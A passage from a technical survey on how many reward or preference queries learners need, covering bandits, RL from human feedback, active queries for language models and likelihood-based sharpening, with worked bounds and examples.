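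This is consistent with the factor of K for classes with a perfect classifier, because the term K/ε is present in both cases. When a perfect classifier exists, full labels require only about 1/ε inputs, so K/ε is K times as many. When none exists, both kinds of learner need 1/ε² inputs to average out the errors, which exceeds K/ε once ε is below 1/K.

### Questions about sets of labels

Hutton and colleagues let the learner test several labels at once. For each input, it picks a set of labels from a fixed collection of sets and finds out whether the correct label is in it. They give the example of a patient with an unknown bacterial infection. Each drug works against a known group of bacteria, so the patient's response to a drug shows whether the bacterium causing the infection belongs to that group.

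The first step is to measure how hard it is to identify one label among a set C of candidates. A plan of questions, in which later questions can depend on earlier answers, splits C into cells of candidates that the plan can't tell apart. The cost of C is

**ρ(C) = the smallest value of (number of questions) × (|C| − 1)/(number of cells − 1)**

over all plans that split C at all. If each question can name only one label, every extra question adds at most one cell, so ten candidates have a cost of 9. If the learner can ask about any set, three questions produce eight cells and the cost is 3 × 9/7, or about 3.9.

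The query dimension, D, adds up these costs over inputs, just as the bandit DS dimension adds up alternatives. The two dimensions are equal when every question names a single label. For 1,000 independent inputs with ten candidates each, D is 9,000 with single-label questions and about 3,900 when questions can name any set of labels.

Hutton and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least about D/ε inputs, with one question for each, and that about D²/ε are enough, up to logarithms. Their algorithm also halves lists of candidates in stages. In each stage it trains a predictor of the oracle's answers, then keeps the candidates whose answers agree closely with the predictions. Both factors of D come from this procedure. Learning to predict the answers takes a number of examples proportional to D. The predictions also have to be very accurate: if halving a list takes τ questions, the error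 rate of the predictor must be several times τ smaller than the error allowed in that stage, because a few wrong answers can eliminate the correct label. In general, τ can be as large as about D. (Hutton and colleagues credit GPT 6 with the proofs behind both of these estimates, and write that they verified them.)

A balanced menu of questions removes the second factor. A menu is balanced if, for every set of candidates, it contains a question that eliminates at least a fixed fraction of them whatever the answer. If that fraction is a third, two questions leave at most four ninths of the candidates, however large D is. Then τ is constant and about D/ε inputs are enough, which matches the lower bound.

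Single-label questions are unbalanced. With 100 candidates, a "no" eliminates only one, so halving the list can take 50 questions. Yet ListCascade needs only about D/ε inputs with single-label questions, because it learns from the occasional "yes". This suggests that the D² may come from the general algorithm rather than the problem, but nobody has shown that D/ε is enough for every menu.

### Common inputs and rare ones

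Hutton and colleagues adapted the proof of the D/ε lower bound from Hanneke and colleagues. The proof works by making informative inputs rare, so it shows something narrower than the bound's apparent implication that a learner needs ten times as many rewards whenever ε becomes ten times smaller.

Suppose one input has probability 1 − 8ε and its label is already certain. Another 100 rare inputs share the remaining 8ε equally. Each works like those in the earlier ten-candidate example, except that the learner can test only one candidate per round. Each has a cost of 9, so their total cost is 900.

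1. After n queries at a rare input, the learner's answer there is right with probability at most 1/2 + n/9. Rewards at other inputs don't help, because the labels are independent. (For classes in which they aren't, the proof reveals the labels of all other inputs to the learner for free, and uses only the doubt that remains.)
2. In T rounds, each rare input appears 8εT/100 times on average. If T = 900/(64ε), this is 9/8 times.
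3. The learner is therefore wrong at each rare input with probability at least 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, and its average error is at least 8ε × 3/8 = 3ε.
4. The rare inputs can contribute at most 8ε to the error. If p is the probability that the error exceeds ε, then 3ε ≤ 8ε·p + ε·(1 − p), so p is at least 2/7.

A learner with this many rounds, about 1,400 at ε = 0.01, thus misses its target more than a quarter of the time. For a general class, the proof uses the input with the lowest cost as the common one. The rare inputs then account for at least half of D, and the bound is D/(128ε).

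Nearly all of these rounds go to the common input, where a reward carries no information. Suppose instead that the learner can skip inputs and can query the same input several times when it appears. It can then reach an average error of ε by searching 87 of the 100 rare inputs to the end and guessing on the other 13. At 5.4 queries per search, this takes about 470 queries, regardless of the value of ε.

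The number of inputs still depends on ε, because the learner has to wait for the rare ones. It must see about 200 rare inputs before 87 different ones have appeared. This takes about 2,500 inputs at ε = 0.01 and 25,000 at ε = 0.001, so the scored fraction falls from 3.5 percent to 0.35 percent.

The one-query-per-round rule hides this difference because Q again equals T. This example requires at least 465 informative queries, and under that rule each one needs a separate rare arrival. The learner therefore needs about 5,800 rounds at ε = 0.01 and 58,000 at ε = 0.001. In the first case, 92 percent of the queries are about a label the learner already knows, and in the second, more than 99 percent are.

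The learner doesn't need to know the common label in advance. Rewards here are noiseless, so it can use selective sampling with K labels, trying labels on the common input until it finds the correct one, which takes at most K − 1 queries, and skipping that input from then on.

Some of the search doesn't have to wait for rare inputs at all. Zhang and colleagues consider a class in which every input has the same label, one of K. A guess on any input then tests that label everywhere. With K = 100, the learner needs exactly 94 rounds for 95 percent confidence, whatever the value of ε. The bandit DS dimension of this class is 99, so a bound of 99/ε would have predicted 9,900 rounds at ε = 0.01. Hanneke and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that at least two inputs contribute to the dimension. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues covers every class by treating the two costs separately.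 Up to a constant it is

**K − 1 + (A + ln(1/δ))/ε,**

where K is the largest number of labels possible at a single input, and A counts only alternatives that can sit on rare inputs while the label of some common input stays fixed. (If A is zero, the confidence term disappears as well.) The first term is the cost of trying labels, and only the second grows as ε shrinks.

None of this proves that a learner can always avoid requesting a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε. In Dasgupta's example of rare positives, the learner could skip labeling any input but still needed about 1/ε labels, because it had no grounds for skipping.

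### When seeing the reward is optional

*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) studies a learner that receives no inputs. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses one of several actions with noisy rewards and decides whether to query the reward, which means to see its value. It receives the reward either way. One of the paper's examples is a restaurant recommender that annoys its users if it asks for ratings too often. The goal is to make few queries and keep regret low, where regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action.

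If one action is strictly best, a learner can achieve the usual low regret over T rounds while querying only about log T rewards. For two actions whose average rewards differ by a gap Δ, it needs about ln T/Δ² queries of each. With Δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 2,800 queries in total over a million rounds and 3,700 over a hundred million, so the fraction of rewards queried falls from 0.3 percent to 0.004 percent. An earlier method by Efroni and co-authors would use its entire query budget, so with a large enough budget it would query every reward.

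The number of queries can't fall much further without the learner choosing worse actions more often. Suppose there are two actions with Δ = 0.1 and noise of variance one. Any learner that chooses the better action at least half the time, but queries the worse action fewer than about 12 times on average, will choose the worse action in at least a quarter of all rounds.

Ties increase the number of queries a learner needs. If two actions are equally good, the learner loses nothing by choosing either one, but under standard assumptions about the noise it still has to make more than order log T queries. This is because it can't distinguish a tie from a very small gap, and even a small gap would eventually matter if the rounds continued forever. The algorithm of Merlis and colleagues tests for smaller and smaller gaps over time. At any point, the number of queries for each tied action is about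 ln T divided by the square of the gap it is then testing for.

In this setting, a learner can keep both its regret and its number of queries low, but that isn't always possible. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* describes problems in which the most informative actions yield low rewards. An extreme case is an action with a mediocre reward whose exact value encodes which other action is best. The learner needs to try this action only once if there is no noise, but repeatedly if the noise is substantial. In one construction with K ordinary actions and substantial noise, the strategy that needs the fewest queries takes on the order of K^(2/3). It uses the informative action to narrow the field to about K^(2/3) candidates and then tests those. For a million actions, this means about 10,000 queries, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with on the order of a million for testing every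 action.

The paper proves that for every d there is a problem that takes between d and 80d queries to solve with 75 percent confidence. Any learner that solves it within its T rounds has an expected regret of at least d/128 in some cases. A different learner keeps its regret to about √T, so when T is proportional to d, its regret grows only like √d. So for large d, no learner can have both the fewest queries and the lowest regret.

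A related split appears in classification, where the factor K leaves the leading term when only the final classifier matters but remains when mistakes during training count. For a large finite class, *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* gives the unavoidable regret as about √(K·T·log|H|), which is √K times the usual value with full labels. A recommender system incurs this extra regret because its trial responses reach real users. If trial responses are used only in training, the learner can choose them only for the information their rewards provide.

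## Counting human queries separately in reinforcement learning, 2021 to 2025

In general reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, the learner's response affects the next input. The learner chooses an action in its current state, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on both. An episode consists of H such steps, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Each state is an input, so T counts the steps or episodes the learner plays.

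Standard algorithms assume that every step comes with its reward. This is reasonable when the reward is a computer game score, but if a person has to supply it, the algorithm needs one human answer per step. Practical systems were already using far fewer answers when Kong and Yang (2023) wrote *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*. They point to a system from 2021 that learned complex tasks in about a million steps with only 100 to 1,000 human answers, and they wanted to explain why so few could be enough.

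The other common motive was the example of InstructGPT, the language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) note in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* that its developers used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, whereas the underlying model, GPT-3, was trained on an internet-scale dataset. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to collect more feedback. However, the count is only of what OpenAI collected, and fewer answers might have been enough.

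The timing of queries also matters. If the learner needs an answer before it can take its next step, people have to be available throughout training, including every time the developers restart it with different settings. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues observe in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* that most of the labelling for InstructGPT didn't depend on later training steps, so people could do it in parallel.

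### Exploring first and asking later

Kong and Yang separate the two costs by splitting training into phases. A person answers questions only in the third step:

1. The learner explores for K episodes without any rewards. It gives itself a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a given state, and follows the policy with the highest expected total bonus.
2. From the state-action pairs it has visited, it selects a small number that would be most informative.
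3. A person labels each selected pair "good" or "bad", and some of the labels may be wrong.
4. The learner fits a model to the labels, uses it to assign a reward of 1 or 0 to every pair, and plans a policy from the transitions it recorded in step 1.

To select the pairs, the learner considers all models of the person's answers that nearly agree with each other on the pairs selected so far. It then adds the pair on which two of these models differ most. This resembles disagreement-based selection in active learning, except that the learner can select all the pairs before it receives any labels, so the person gets one batch of questions. The learner can also reuse the recorded episodes for other tasks in the same environment, each of which needs only a new batch of labels.

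In this literature, ε is how far the policy's expected total reward falls short of the best possible. If an episode has one step and rewards are 0 or 1, ε is the share of inputs on which the policy chooses a bad action although a good one exists, which matches its earlier meaning.

The reward gap Δ measures how reliable the person is. For every state-action pair, the probability that the person answers "good" is more than Δ away from one half, and the true reward is whichever answer is more likely. An expert who is always right at least 80 percent of the time gives Δ = 0.3. Let d be the complexity of the set of possible models, which for linear models is about the number of features. The query bound then follows in four steps, leaving out constants and logarithms:

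1. If the estimated probability of "good" is within Δ of the true one, it is on the correct side of one half. The learner then has the exact reward for that pair.
2. The learner always selects the pair with the largest remaining disagreement between models. After N selections, these disagreements add up to at most about d√N, because models of limited complexity can't keep differing on new pairs while agreeing on all the old ones.
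3. The disagreement on any given pair never grows as the learner selects more pairs. The largest disagreement left at the end is therefore no larger than the average, which is d/√N.
4. This falls below Δ when N is about d²/Δ². The reward is then correct for every pair the learner visited, whether or not the person labelled it.

The learner repeats this for each of the H steps in an episode. For an environment with S states and A actions, the two costs are

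**Q ≈ H·d²/Δ², with T ≈ H⁴SA/ε² episodes**

when ε is small. The query cost doesn't depend on ε because the learner doesn't need a more precise reward once every visited pair is on the correct side of one half. A stricter target requires more exploration, to learn how the environment behaves and to make the learned reward reliable on pairs the learner hasn't visited. If ε becomes ten times smaller, T grows by a factor of 100 and Q stays the same, so the scored fraction falls by a factor of 100.

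### What the simulations show

Kong and Yang tested the method on randomly generated environments with two steps per episode, 20 states and a reward model with five features. They fixed the exploration phase at 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 trials. With Δ = 0.05, the active learner needed about 70 queries to find a policy within 0.02 of the best one, while a version that chose its queries at random from the same pool needed about 200. To get within 0.01, the active learner needed about 150 queries, or 7.5 for every 100 steps of exploration. Because the number of steps was fixed, the simulation doesn't show how many steps each target required.

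With 100 queries, the average error fell as the gap Δ grew, from 0.05 at Δ = 0.02 to 0.02 at Δ = 0.05 and 0.005 at Δ = 0.1.

These results agree with the direction of the theory but not with its size. For d = 5 and Δ = 0.05, the expression d²/Δ² gives 10,000 queries for each of the two steps, far more than the 150 the learner used. The number of queries also depended on ε in this range, although the expression does not, and roughly doubled when the permitted error fell from 0.02 to 0.01. Both differences probably arise because the theorem guarantees the correct reward for every visited pair, including those on which the person is right only 55 percent of the time. Most pairs are easier, so a policy can be nearly optimal long before every reward is correct. The bound is therefore an upper limit on the number of queries, and below it a better policy still requires more of them.

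The query bound also depends on ε if some pairs can be arbitrarily close to one half. Kong and Yang analyse a weaker assumption, under which such pairs exist but are rare. Their learner must then choose Δ small enough that only about one in K pairs has a smaller margin. If the pairs near one half are evenly spread, Δ is about 1/K and the query bound is proportional to K². Since K grows like 1/ε², the bound grows like 1/ε⁴. This exceeds the number of steps the learner takes, so the bound no longer guarantees fewer queries than asking about every step. If Δ is unknown, the learner can try one half, one quarter and so on, checking each time whether its estimates are clear enough, which adds only a logarithmic factor.

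### Comparisons without a gap

People can compare two responses instead of labelling single ones. The usual model of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers the first response as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the first response's reward minus the second's. If the rewards are equal, the person chooses each response half the time, and if they differ by 1, the person chooses the better one 73 percent of the time.

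The learner needs this noise to work out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one action always leads to a mediocre outcome, and another leads to a good outcome 60 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise. Let the good outcome be worth 1 and the bad one 0. The second action is better if the mediocre outcome is worth 0.5, but the first is better if it is worth 0.7. A person who always prefers the better outcome would give the same answers in both cases, so no number of comparisons between outcomes would show which action is better. If the probability of each answer depends in a known way on the difference in value, the learner can estimate that difference from how often each answer occurs. Wang and colleagues prove that without such a relationship, finding the best policy can be impossible.

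One reduction turns comparisons into numerical rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the reward functions that fit the comparisons so far disagree about a response, people compare that response with one fixed reference response many times. The reduction converts the share of wins into a reward, stores it, and discards the reward functions that don't fit it.

The number of episodes is the same as for the underlying algorithm. For an environment with S states and A actions, the bounds are about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(c²ε²) comparisons, where c is the smallest slope of the probability curve. Both numbers now grow as 1/ε². Rewards can take any value in this setting and there is no gap, so a better policy requires a more precise estimate of the reward.

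The ratio Q/T therefore stays constant as ε shrinks, but the scored fraction doesn't, because the learner requests comparisons for only about SA different state-action pairs and repeats each one more often. With 200 pairs, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and a slope of one quarter, the steepest possible, the formulas give 20 million episodes and 6.4 billion comparisons, or about 32 million per pair. The formulas leave out constants and are upper bounds, so these numbers are a poor guide to what a real learner would need, but they do show that Q can be far larger than the number of scored inputs.

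The result also relies on repeated answers being independent, but a person who sees the same two responses again will probably give the same answer. Wang and colleagues raise this problem for a related result, in which people rank K responses at once. Under the standard model of rankings, one ranking is worth about K/2 independent comparisons, which cuts the number of queries by a factor of up to order K. They think one person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently, so this saving may be an artifact of the model.

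Wang and colleagues also modified one algorithm directly instead of using their reduction. This made the query bound linear in the complexity of the reward rather than cubic, but the number of queries now also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

### Collecting every comparison in one batch

The reduction by Wang and colleagues still requires human feedback during training, although only in a limited number of batches. The method by Zhan and colleagues collects all of its feedback in one batch. The learner first builds an approximate model of the environment without any rewards. It then selects pairs of policies whose expected behaviour differs in ways that earlier pairs don't cover, and runs each policy once to get two episodes for people to compare. After people have compared all the pairs, the learner fits a reward function to their answers and computes a policy.

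Like Wang and colleagues, they assume no gap, and the number of comparisons in their theorem again depends on ε, growing as d²/ε². The learner gets a label for every pair of episodes it generates for comparison, so the unscored inputs are those it used to build its model of the environment.

The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward of an episode, because a comparison provides little information when its outcome is nearly certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better of two episodes 99.3 percent of the time if their total rewards differ by 5, and their answers would be almost the same if the difference were 6. Zhan and colleagues therefore also study comparisons between single actions, where the differences can be much smaller than between whole episodes.

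Exploring before asking can increase the sample cost. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting good data in advance for learning a reward is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. In the bounds for finite environments, Kong and Yang's method needs about H times as many episodes as the reduction, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With ten-step episodes, the developer would need about ten times as much exploration to ask people everything at once.

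### When every round may need a query

Sekhari and colleagues return to the simpler setting in which inputs arrive one after another and don't depend on the learner's responses. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses two responses and decides whether to have an expert compare them. The learner tries to keep both the number of comparisons and the regret low.

The method applies selective sampling to comparisons. For each new input, the learner lists the responses that are best according to at least one preference function that still fits the answers so far. If the list has only one response, that response must be the best, so the learner chooses it without querying. If the list is longer, the learner requests a comparison. The learner can therefore lose reward only in rounds when it queries.

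Let Δ now be the smallest amount by which the best response beats any other, over all inputs. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of possible responses, the bounds are

**regret ≈ min(√T, d/Δ) and Q ≈ min(T, d²/Δ²),**

where d again measures the complexity of the preference functions. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ. The table shows the share of rounds with a query that the second bound allows for d = 10.

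| Rounds, T | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

The bound is below T only if Δ is larger than d/√T. Without a gap, it allows a query in every round.

Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, restate a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues that comes close to showing that the queries are necessary, which an upper bound alone doesn't do. A learner that guarantees regret of at most order T^(1−β) over T rounds must make at least order T^(2β) queries on some problems. With β = 1/2, which gives the lowest regret any learner can guarantee, it must make queries in at least a fixed fraction of all rounds.

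A regret of T^(1−β) means an average loss of e = T^(−β) per round, and achieving it requires 1/e² queries. This is because two responses may differ by only about e, and it takes about 1/e² comparisons to find out which is better. A learner that makes fewer comparisons will choose the worse response in a substantial share of rounds. Ignoring constants, an average loss of 0.1 percent over a million rounds requires a million queries, but a loss of 1 percent requires only 10,000, or a query in 1 percent of rounds.

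The learner therefore has to query a fixed fraction of inputs only if it must keep improving as fast as the number of inputs, T, allows. If the quality target is fixed while T grows, this lower bound stays at 1/e² and the fraction of inputs queried can fall towards zero.

Wu and Sun's algorithm applies this to full reinforcement learning. It pairs an episode from the learner's latest policy with one from the previous policy, because two episodes from the same policy become more alike as training goes on and comparing them would reveal less. It then draws two random reward functions from those that are plausible given the earlier answers, and measures how much they disagree on average about the pair. It requests a comparison only if this average exceeds a threshold, so near-ties don't lead to endless queries. The trade-off between regret and queries matches the lower bound in its dependence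 on T, but the dependence on other quantities is looser. For example, the query bound contains a factor of d⁴.

Sekhari and colleagues also extend their method to imitation learning, in which an expert trains a learner. The expert compares two actions by how well he would do if he took over after each one. The learner can sometimes outperform the expert, because recognising the better of two actions is easier than always taking it.

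### Active queries for language models

The full regret bound of Sekhari and colleagues grows with the number of possible responses, which is a problem for language models because that number is extremely large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes this dependence for rewards that are linear in d known features. Its method has a regret bound of d²/Δ and needs about d²/Δ² queries.

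The query bound has a short derivation. For each pair of responses, the learner computes an uncertainty u, which is large if earlier queries reveal little about the difference between the two. The error in the estimated difference is at most about √d·u, so if u is below Δ/√d, the error is smaller than the gap Δ and the learner can skip the query. Each query reduces uncertainty about similar pairs, and a standard result limits the sum of u² over all queries to about d. Because the learner queries only when u is at least Δ/√d, each query adds at least Δ²/d to this sum. There can therefore be at most about d²/Δ² queries.

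Ji and colleagues then built a practical version for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method requests a human label only when the model is uncertain which of two responses people would prefer. Otherwise it uses the model's prediction as the label.

They used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model, zephyr-7b-beta, on an existing dataset of 62,000 preference pairs. The method selected about half of the labels, and the resulting model scored 0.35 percent higher on a collection of standard benchmarks than one trained on all of them. The small difference is weak evidence that the selection improved the model, but the experiment suggests that about 30,000 of the labels were unnecessary for this result.

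The experiment doesn't test the theory's main prediction, that the number of queries levels off as the number of inputs grows. The method saved half the labels on one dataset, but a learner that always needs half the labels would give the same result. The guarantee also assumes fixed features and a valid measure of uncertainty, but a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The method then doesn't request a label and trains the model further on its own mistake. In 1994, Cohn and colleagues' neural network similarly never requested labels in a region that it had confidently misclassified.

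### Feedback that is wrong on some inputs

All these bounds allow people to make random mistakes, but they assume that the answers favour the better response on every input. Suppose that on 2 percent of inputs, people systematically prefer the worse response, perhaps because it sounds more convincing. More queries on those inputs then only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. If two reward functions differ only on these inputs, and people would give the same answers under both, the learner can't tell them apart however many times it queries those people. It therefore can't guarantee good behaviour on more than 98 percent of inputs, whatever T and Q are.

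To do better, the learner needs a second source of feedback that is reliable on those inputs, such as a specialist who checks the facts. The number of checks depends on whether the learner can recognise the affected inputs. Suppose nothing learned on one input carries over to another, and the goal is to reduce the share of bad inputs from 2 percent to 1 percent. The specialist has to check 1 percent of all inputs if the learner knows which ones are affected, but about half of all inputs if it doesn't, because a random check finds an affected input only one time in 50.

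*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a 2025 preprint, addresses feedback that is biased on a fraction of contexts. In this setting, it matters whether a rate counts inputs or queries. Suppose the bias follows a single pattern, so the learner only has to decide between two reward functions that differ on the affected 2 percent of inputs. Suppose also that the specialist gives noisy answers that favour the correct function 55 percent of the time. The decision takes about 1/0.05², or 400, answers on affected inputs. If the learner queries inputs at random, it needs about 400/0.02 = 20,000 queries. If it can recognise the affected inputs, it needs only about 400 queries, but it still has to observe about 20,000 inputs to find 400 affected ones. Knowing where the feedback is unreliable therefore makes Q 50 times smaller but leaves T unchanged, unless the specialist can give several independent answers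 about the same input.

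## The base model's success rate as the price per prompt, 2024 to 2026

Guessing among all K possible responses takes about K reward queries to find a correct one, which is too many when the responses are texts. Post-training is practical because the base model is already right some of the time, so finding a correct response takes about 1/α queries, where α is the model's success rate on the prompt.

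*Blind Spots* (2026) reports how often models succeeded at a set of command-line tasks. Each model made 32 attempts per task, and a test program graded every attempt. On the TBLITE benchmark, the small model Tmax-9B succeeded in 55.1 percent of single attempts, and it solved 84.0 percent of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, a frontier model, succeeded in 72.8 percent of single attempts. So a weak model with a checker and 32 attempts can solve more tasks than a strong model with one attempt.

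Tmax-9B's success rate also varies widely between tasks. If it had a 55.1 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt, 32 attempts per task would solve practically all of them. But 16 percent remained unsolved, so its success rate on those tasks must be very low or zero.

### Hard prompts and the average price

If the success rate on a prompt is p, then k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially in k. The share of prompts still unsolved after k draws each falls much more slowly. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that this share falls like k^(−a) if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that such a power law appears only if enough prompts have success rates close to zero to form a tail of this kind.

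The number of draws needed per prompt therefore depends on the fraction of prompts the learner must solve. Suppose that a share √q of prompts have a success rate below q (a = 1/2), so 10 percent are below 0.01 and 1 percent are below 0.0001. A learner that may fail on 10 percent of prompts can stop after 78 draws on each, and it averages about 15 because most searches end early. If it may fail on only 1 percent, it has to allow about 7,850 draws per prompt, and the average rises to about 156. If it has to solve every prompt, the average is infinite.

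### The sharpening framework

In December 2024, Huang and colleagues made the base model's success rate part of a formal count of scored responses. Their learner observes T prompts, draws N responses to each from the base model, and sees a score for every response. The total number of scored responses is T·N, which they write as m = n·N. The goal is still to put probability at least 1 − t on the best response for all but a share ε of prompts.

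The score is the base model's own probability for the response, so the total counts calls to the model rather than outside rewards. Here, α is the probability of the model's most likely response, which counts as the best one.

A model has to be trained to produce its own most probable text because finding that text among all possible ones can be computationally intractable, even though drawing a text from the model and computing its probability are both easy. Training does this search once so that it doesn't have to be repeated for every user. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the benefit as computational rather than statistical, because good responses become easier to sample but the model gains no new information.

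The simplest algorithm keeps the most probable of the N responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the results. Let C be the average of 1/α over all prompts, which Huang and colleagues call the coverage coefficient, and let |Π| be the number of models that training could produce. Leaving out constants and the confidence level, the share of bad prompts is at most about

**log|Π|/(t·T) + C·log(2/t)/N.**

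The first term is the error from training on only T prompts. The second covers prompts on which N draws are too few to find the best response. It follows from Markov's inequality, because at most a fraction C/M of prompts can have 1/α above M. Bringing both terms down to ε requires T to grow like 1/ε and N like C/ε, so the total number of draws, TN, grows like C/ε².

### Fixed and adaptive allocation

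Huang and colleagues prove that no learner with a fixed N can do much better in the worst case, but that a learner can if it decides after each draw whether to draw again or move on to the next prompt. Their two lower bounds, without constants and a factor of about log(C/ε), are

**fixed N: C·log|Π|/ε² draws; adaptive: C·log|Π|/ε draws.**

Both come from the same construction. One prompt is very common, and the base model always answers it the same way. Rare prompts, say 100 of them, together make up 16ε of the distribution. On each of these, the base model chooses evenly among M responses, except that one is twice as likely as any other. The learner has to find that response, and each draw finds it with probability 2/M.

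With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, C is about 81. The rare prompts make up 16 percent of the distribution, so the learner has to solve 94 of the 100 rare prompts. An adaptive learner stops after one draw at the common prompt because it observes that the response has probability 1. At a rare prompt it stops as soon as it finds the likelier response, which takes 500 draws on average, so it needs about 47,000 draws for the 94 prompts. A learner with a fixed N spends 84 percent of its draws on the common prompt and also keeps drawing at rare prompts it has already solved. Even with one draw per arriving prompt, which spreads its draws most evenly, it needs about 870,000 draws.

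At ε = 0.001, the rare prompts are ten times rarer. C is fixed in the theorem, so they can also be ten times harder, with M = 10,000. The adaptive learner needs about 470,000 draws, and the learner with a fixed allocation needs about 87 million. Adaptive allocation removes one factor of 1/ε because the share of draws that go to rare prompts under a fixed allocation is proportional to ε.

The adaptive bound still has a factor of 1/ε because the prompts are harder, not because there are more of them. If M stayed at 1,000, the adaptive learner would need about 47,000 draws on the rare prompts at either value of ε. Only its sample cost would rise, from about 1,700 prompts to about 17,000, as in the earlier example with rare inputs.

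A more general version of the theorem replaces C with the r-th root of the average of 1/α^r, so a larger r leaves less room for prompts that are both rare and extremely hard. The adaptive bound then grows like 1/ε^(1/r) and the fixed bound like 1/ε^(1+1/r). For large r, the number of draws that an adaptive learner provably needs hardly depends on ε, but the two bounds still differ by a factor of 1/ε.

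### Knowing when to stop

A learner with a checker can stop as soon as a response passes, because that response is correct, but when it has only likelihoods, there could always be a more probable response that it hasn't drawn yet. Huang and colleagues therefore have the learner stop after k draws if the most probable response so far has probability at least μ/k, where μ = ln(2/t). For t = 0.1, μ is about 3, so the learner can stop after six draws if it has drawn a response with probability 0.5, but it needs 300 draws if its most probable response has probability 0.01.

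No response has a probability above α, so the learner makes at least μ/α draws before the rule stops it. By then, the chance that it has missed the best response is at most e^(−μ) = t/2. The expected number of draws is at most (μ + 1)/α, so the average over prompts is proportional to C. The learner still needs about log|Π|/(t·ε) prompts, so it makes about C·log|Π|/(t·ε) draws in total, up to a factor logarithmic in 1/t. For a fixed quality level, this matches the adaptive lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

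The algorithm still draws from the base model on every prompt it observes, so its scored fraction is one. It makes fewer draws on easy prompts but never skips any, so its total grows like 1/ε even when no prompt is especially hard.

Huang and colleagues also analyse an algorithm based on direct preference optimization that uses only two responses per prompt. It adjusts the model until differences in its output probabilities reflect differences in the base model's likelihoods. The table compares the three methods for C = 10 and ε = 0.01, omitting constants, logarithms, the complexity of the model class and the dependence on t.

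| Method | Prompts | Draws per prompt | Total draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed N, train on the likeliest response | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Adaptive stopping | 100 | 10 on average | 1,000 |
| Two responses per prompt | 50,000 | 2 | 100,000 |

The fixed-N and two-response methods need the same total number of draws but very different numbers of prompts, so they score equally on Huang and colleagues' measure. Someone with few prompts and a fast model would prefer many draws per prompt. The two-response method also needs a margin γ, meaning the best response is at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other, and its total grows like 1/γ². Its coverage condition is stricter because it has to hold for every model that training could produce.

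The number of draws needed doesn't always depend on coverage. If the log-likelihoods are linear in d known features, apart from a normalising term, information about one response also helps predict the likelihood of others. Huang and colleagues show that an algorithm that deliberately explores unusual responses then needs a number of draws polynomial in d, with no dependence on C. In some of these cases, C grows exponentially with d, and so does the number of draws needed for training on the best of N. The exploring algorithm has slightly more access, since it can query the likelihood of any text, not only texts drawn from the base model.

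### When the likeliest response is wrong

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an exact condition for when one form of sharpening raises the success rate. This form raises every response's probability to a power b and rescales the results to sum to one. The rate of change of the success rate with respect to b equals the covariance between the true reward and the log-likelihood. Sharpening therefore helps on a prompt when correct responses tend to be the more likely ones, and hurts when they tend to be less likely.

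Whether squaring and renormalizing the base model's probabilities raises its success rate depends on how the remaining probability is split among wrong responses. Suppose the base model gives the correct response with probability 0.4. If there are two wrong responses with probability 0.3 each, squaring raises the success rate to 0.16/0.34, or 47 percent. If there is a single wrong response with probability 0.6, squaring lowers it to 0.16/0.52, or 31 percent. In both cases, a learner with an outside reward would need 2.5 queries on average to find the correct response.

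Huang and colleagues tested likelihood as a score by drawing up to 50 responses per prompt and keeping the most likely one. Across their tasks and models, this was always more accurate than a single random draw. Compared with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step, it was better for some combinations of task and model and worse for others. Accuracy usually levelled off after 10 or 20 draws, and in some cases it fell with more draws. Some base models were too weak for their likelihoods to be informative, and in other cases the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning.

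They then fine-tuned two models on the selected responses. Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose 19 percent above its greedy baseline on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, but only 1.8 percent on the easier GSM8k. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they probably overstate what a developer without the correct answers could achieve.

With 50 draws, the models almost always produced at least one correct response, so a reliable outside reward would have found far more correct responses. On the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, this is weak evidence of the models' ability, because random guessing would also produce a correct answer within 50 tries. A larger Q doesn't close the gap with an outside reward if the score is the model's own likelihood. The guarantee of sharpening on a share 1 − ε of prompts guarantees correctness only where the model's most likely response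 is correct.

### Scoring every response to every prompt

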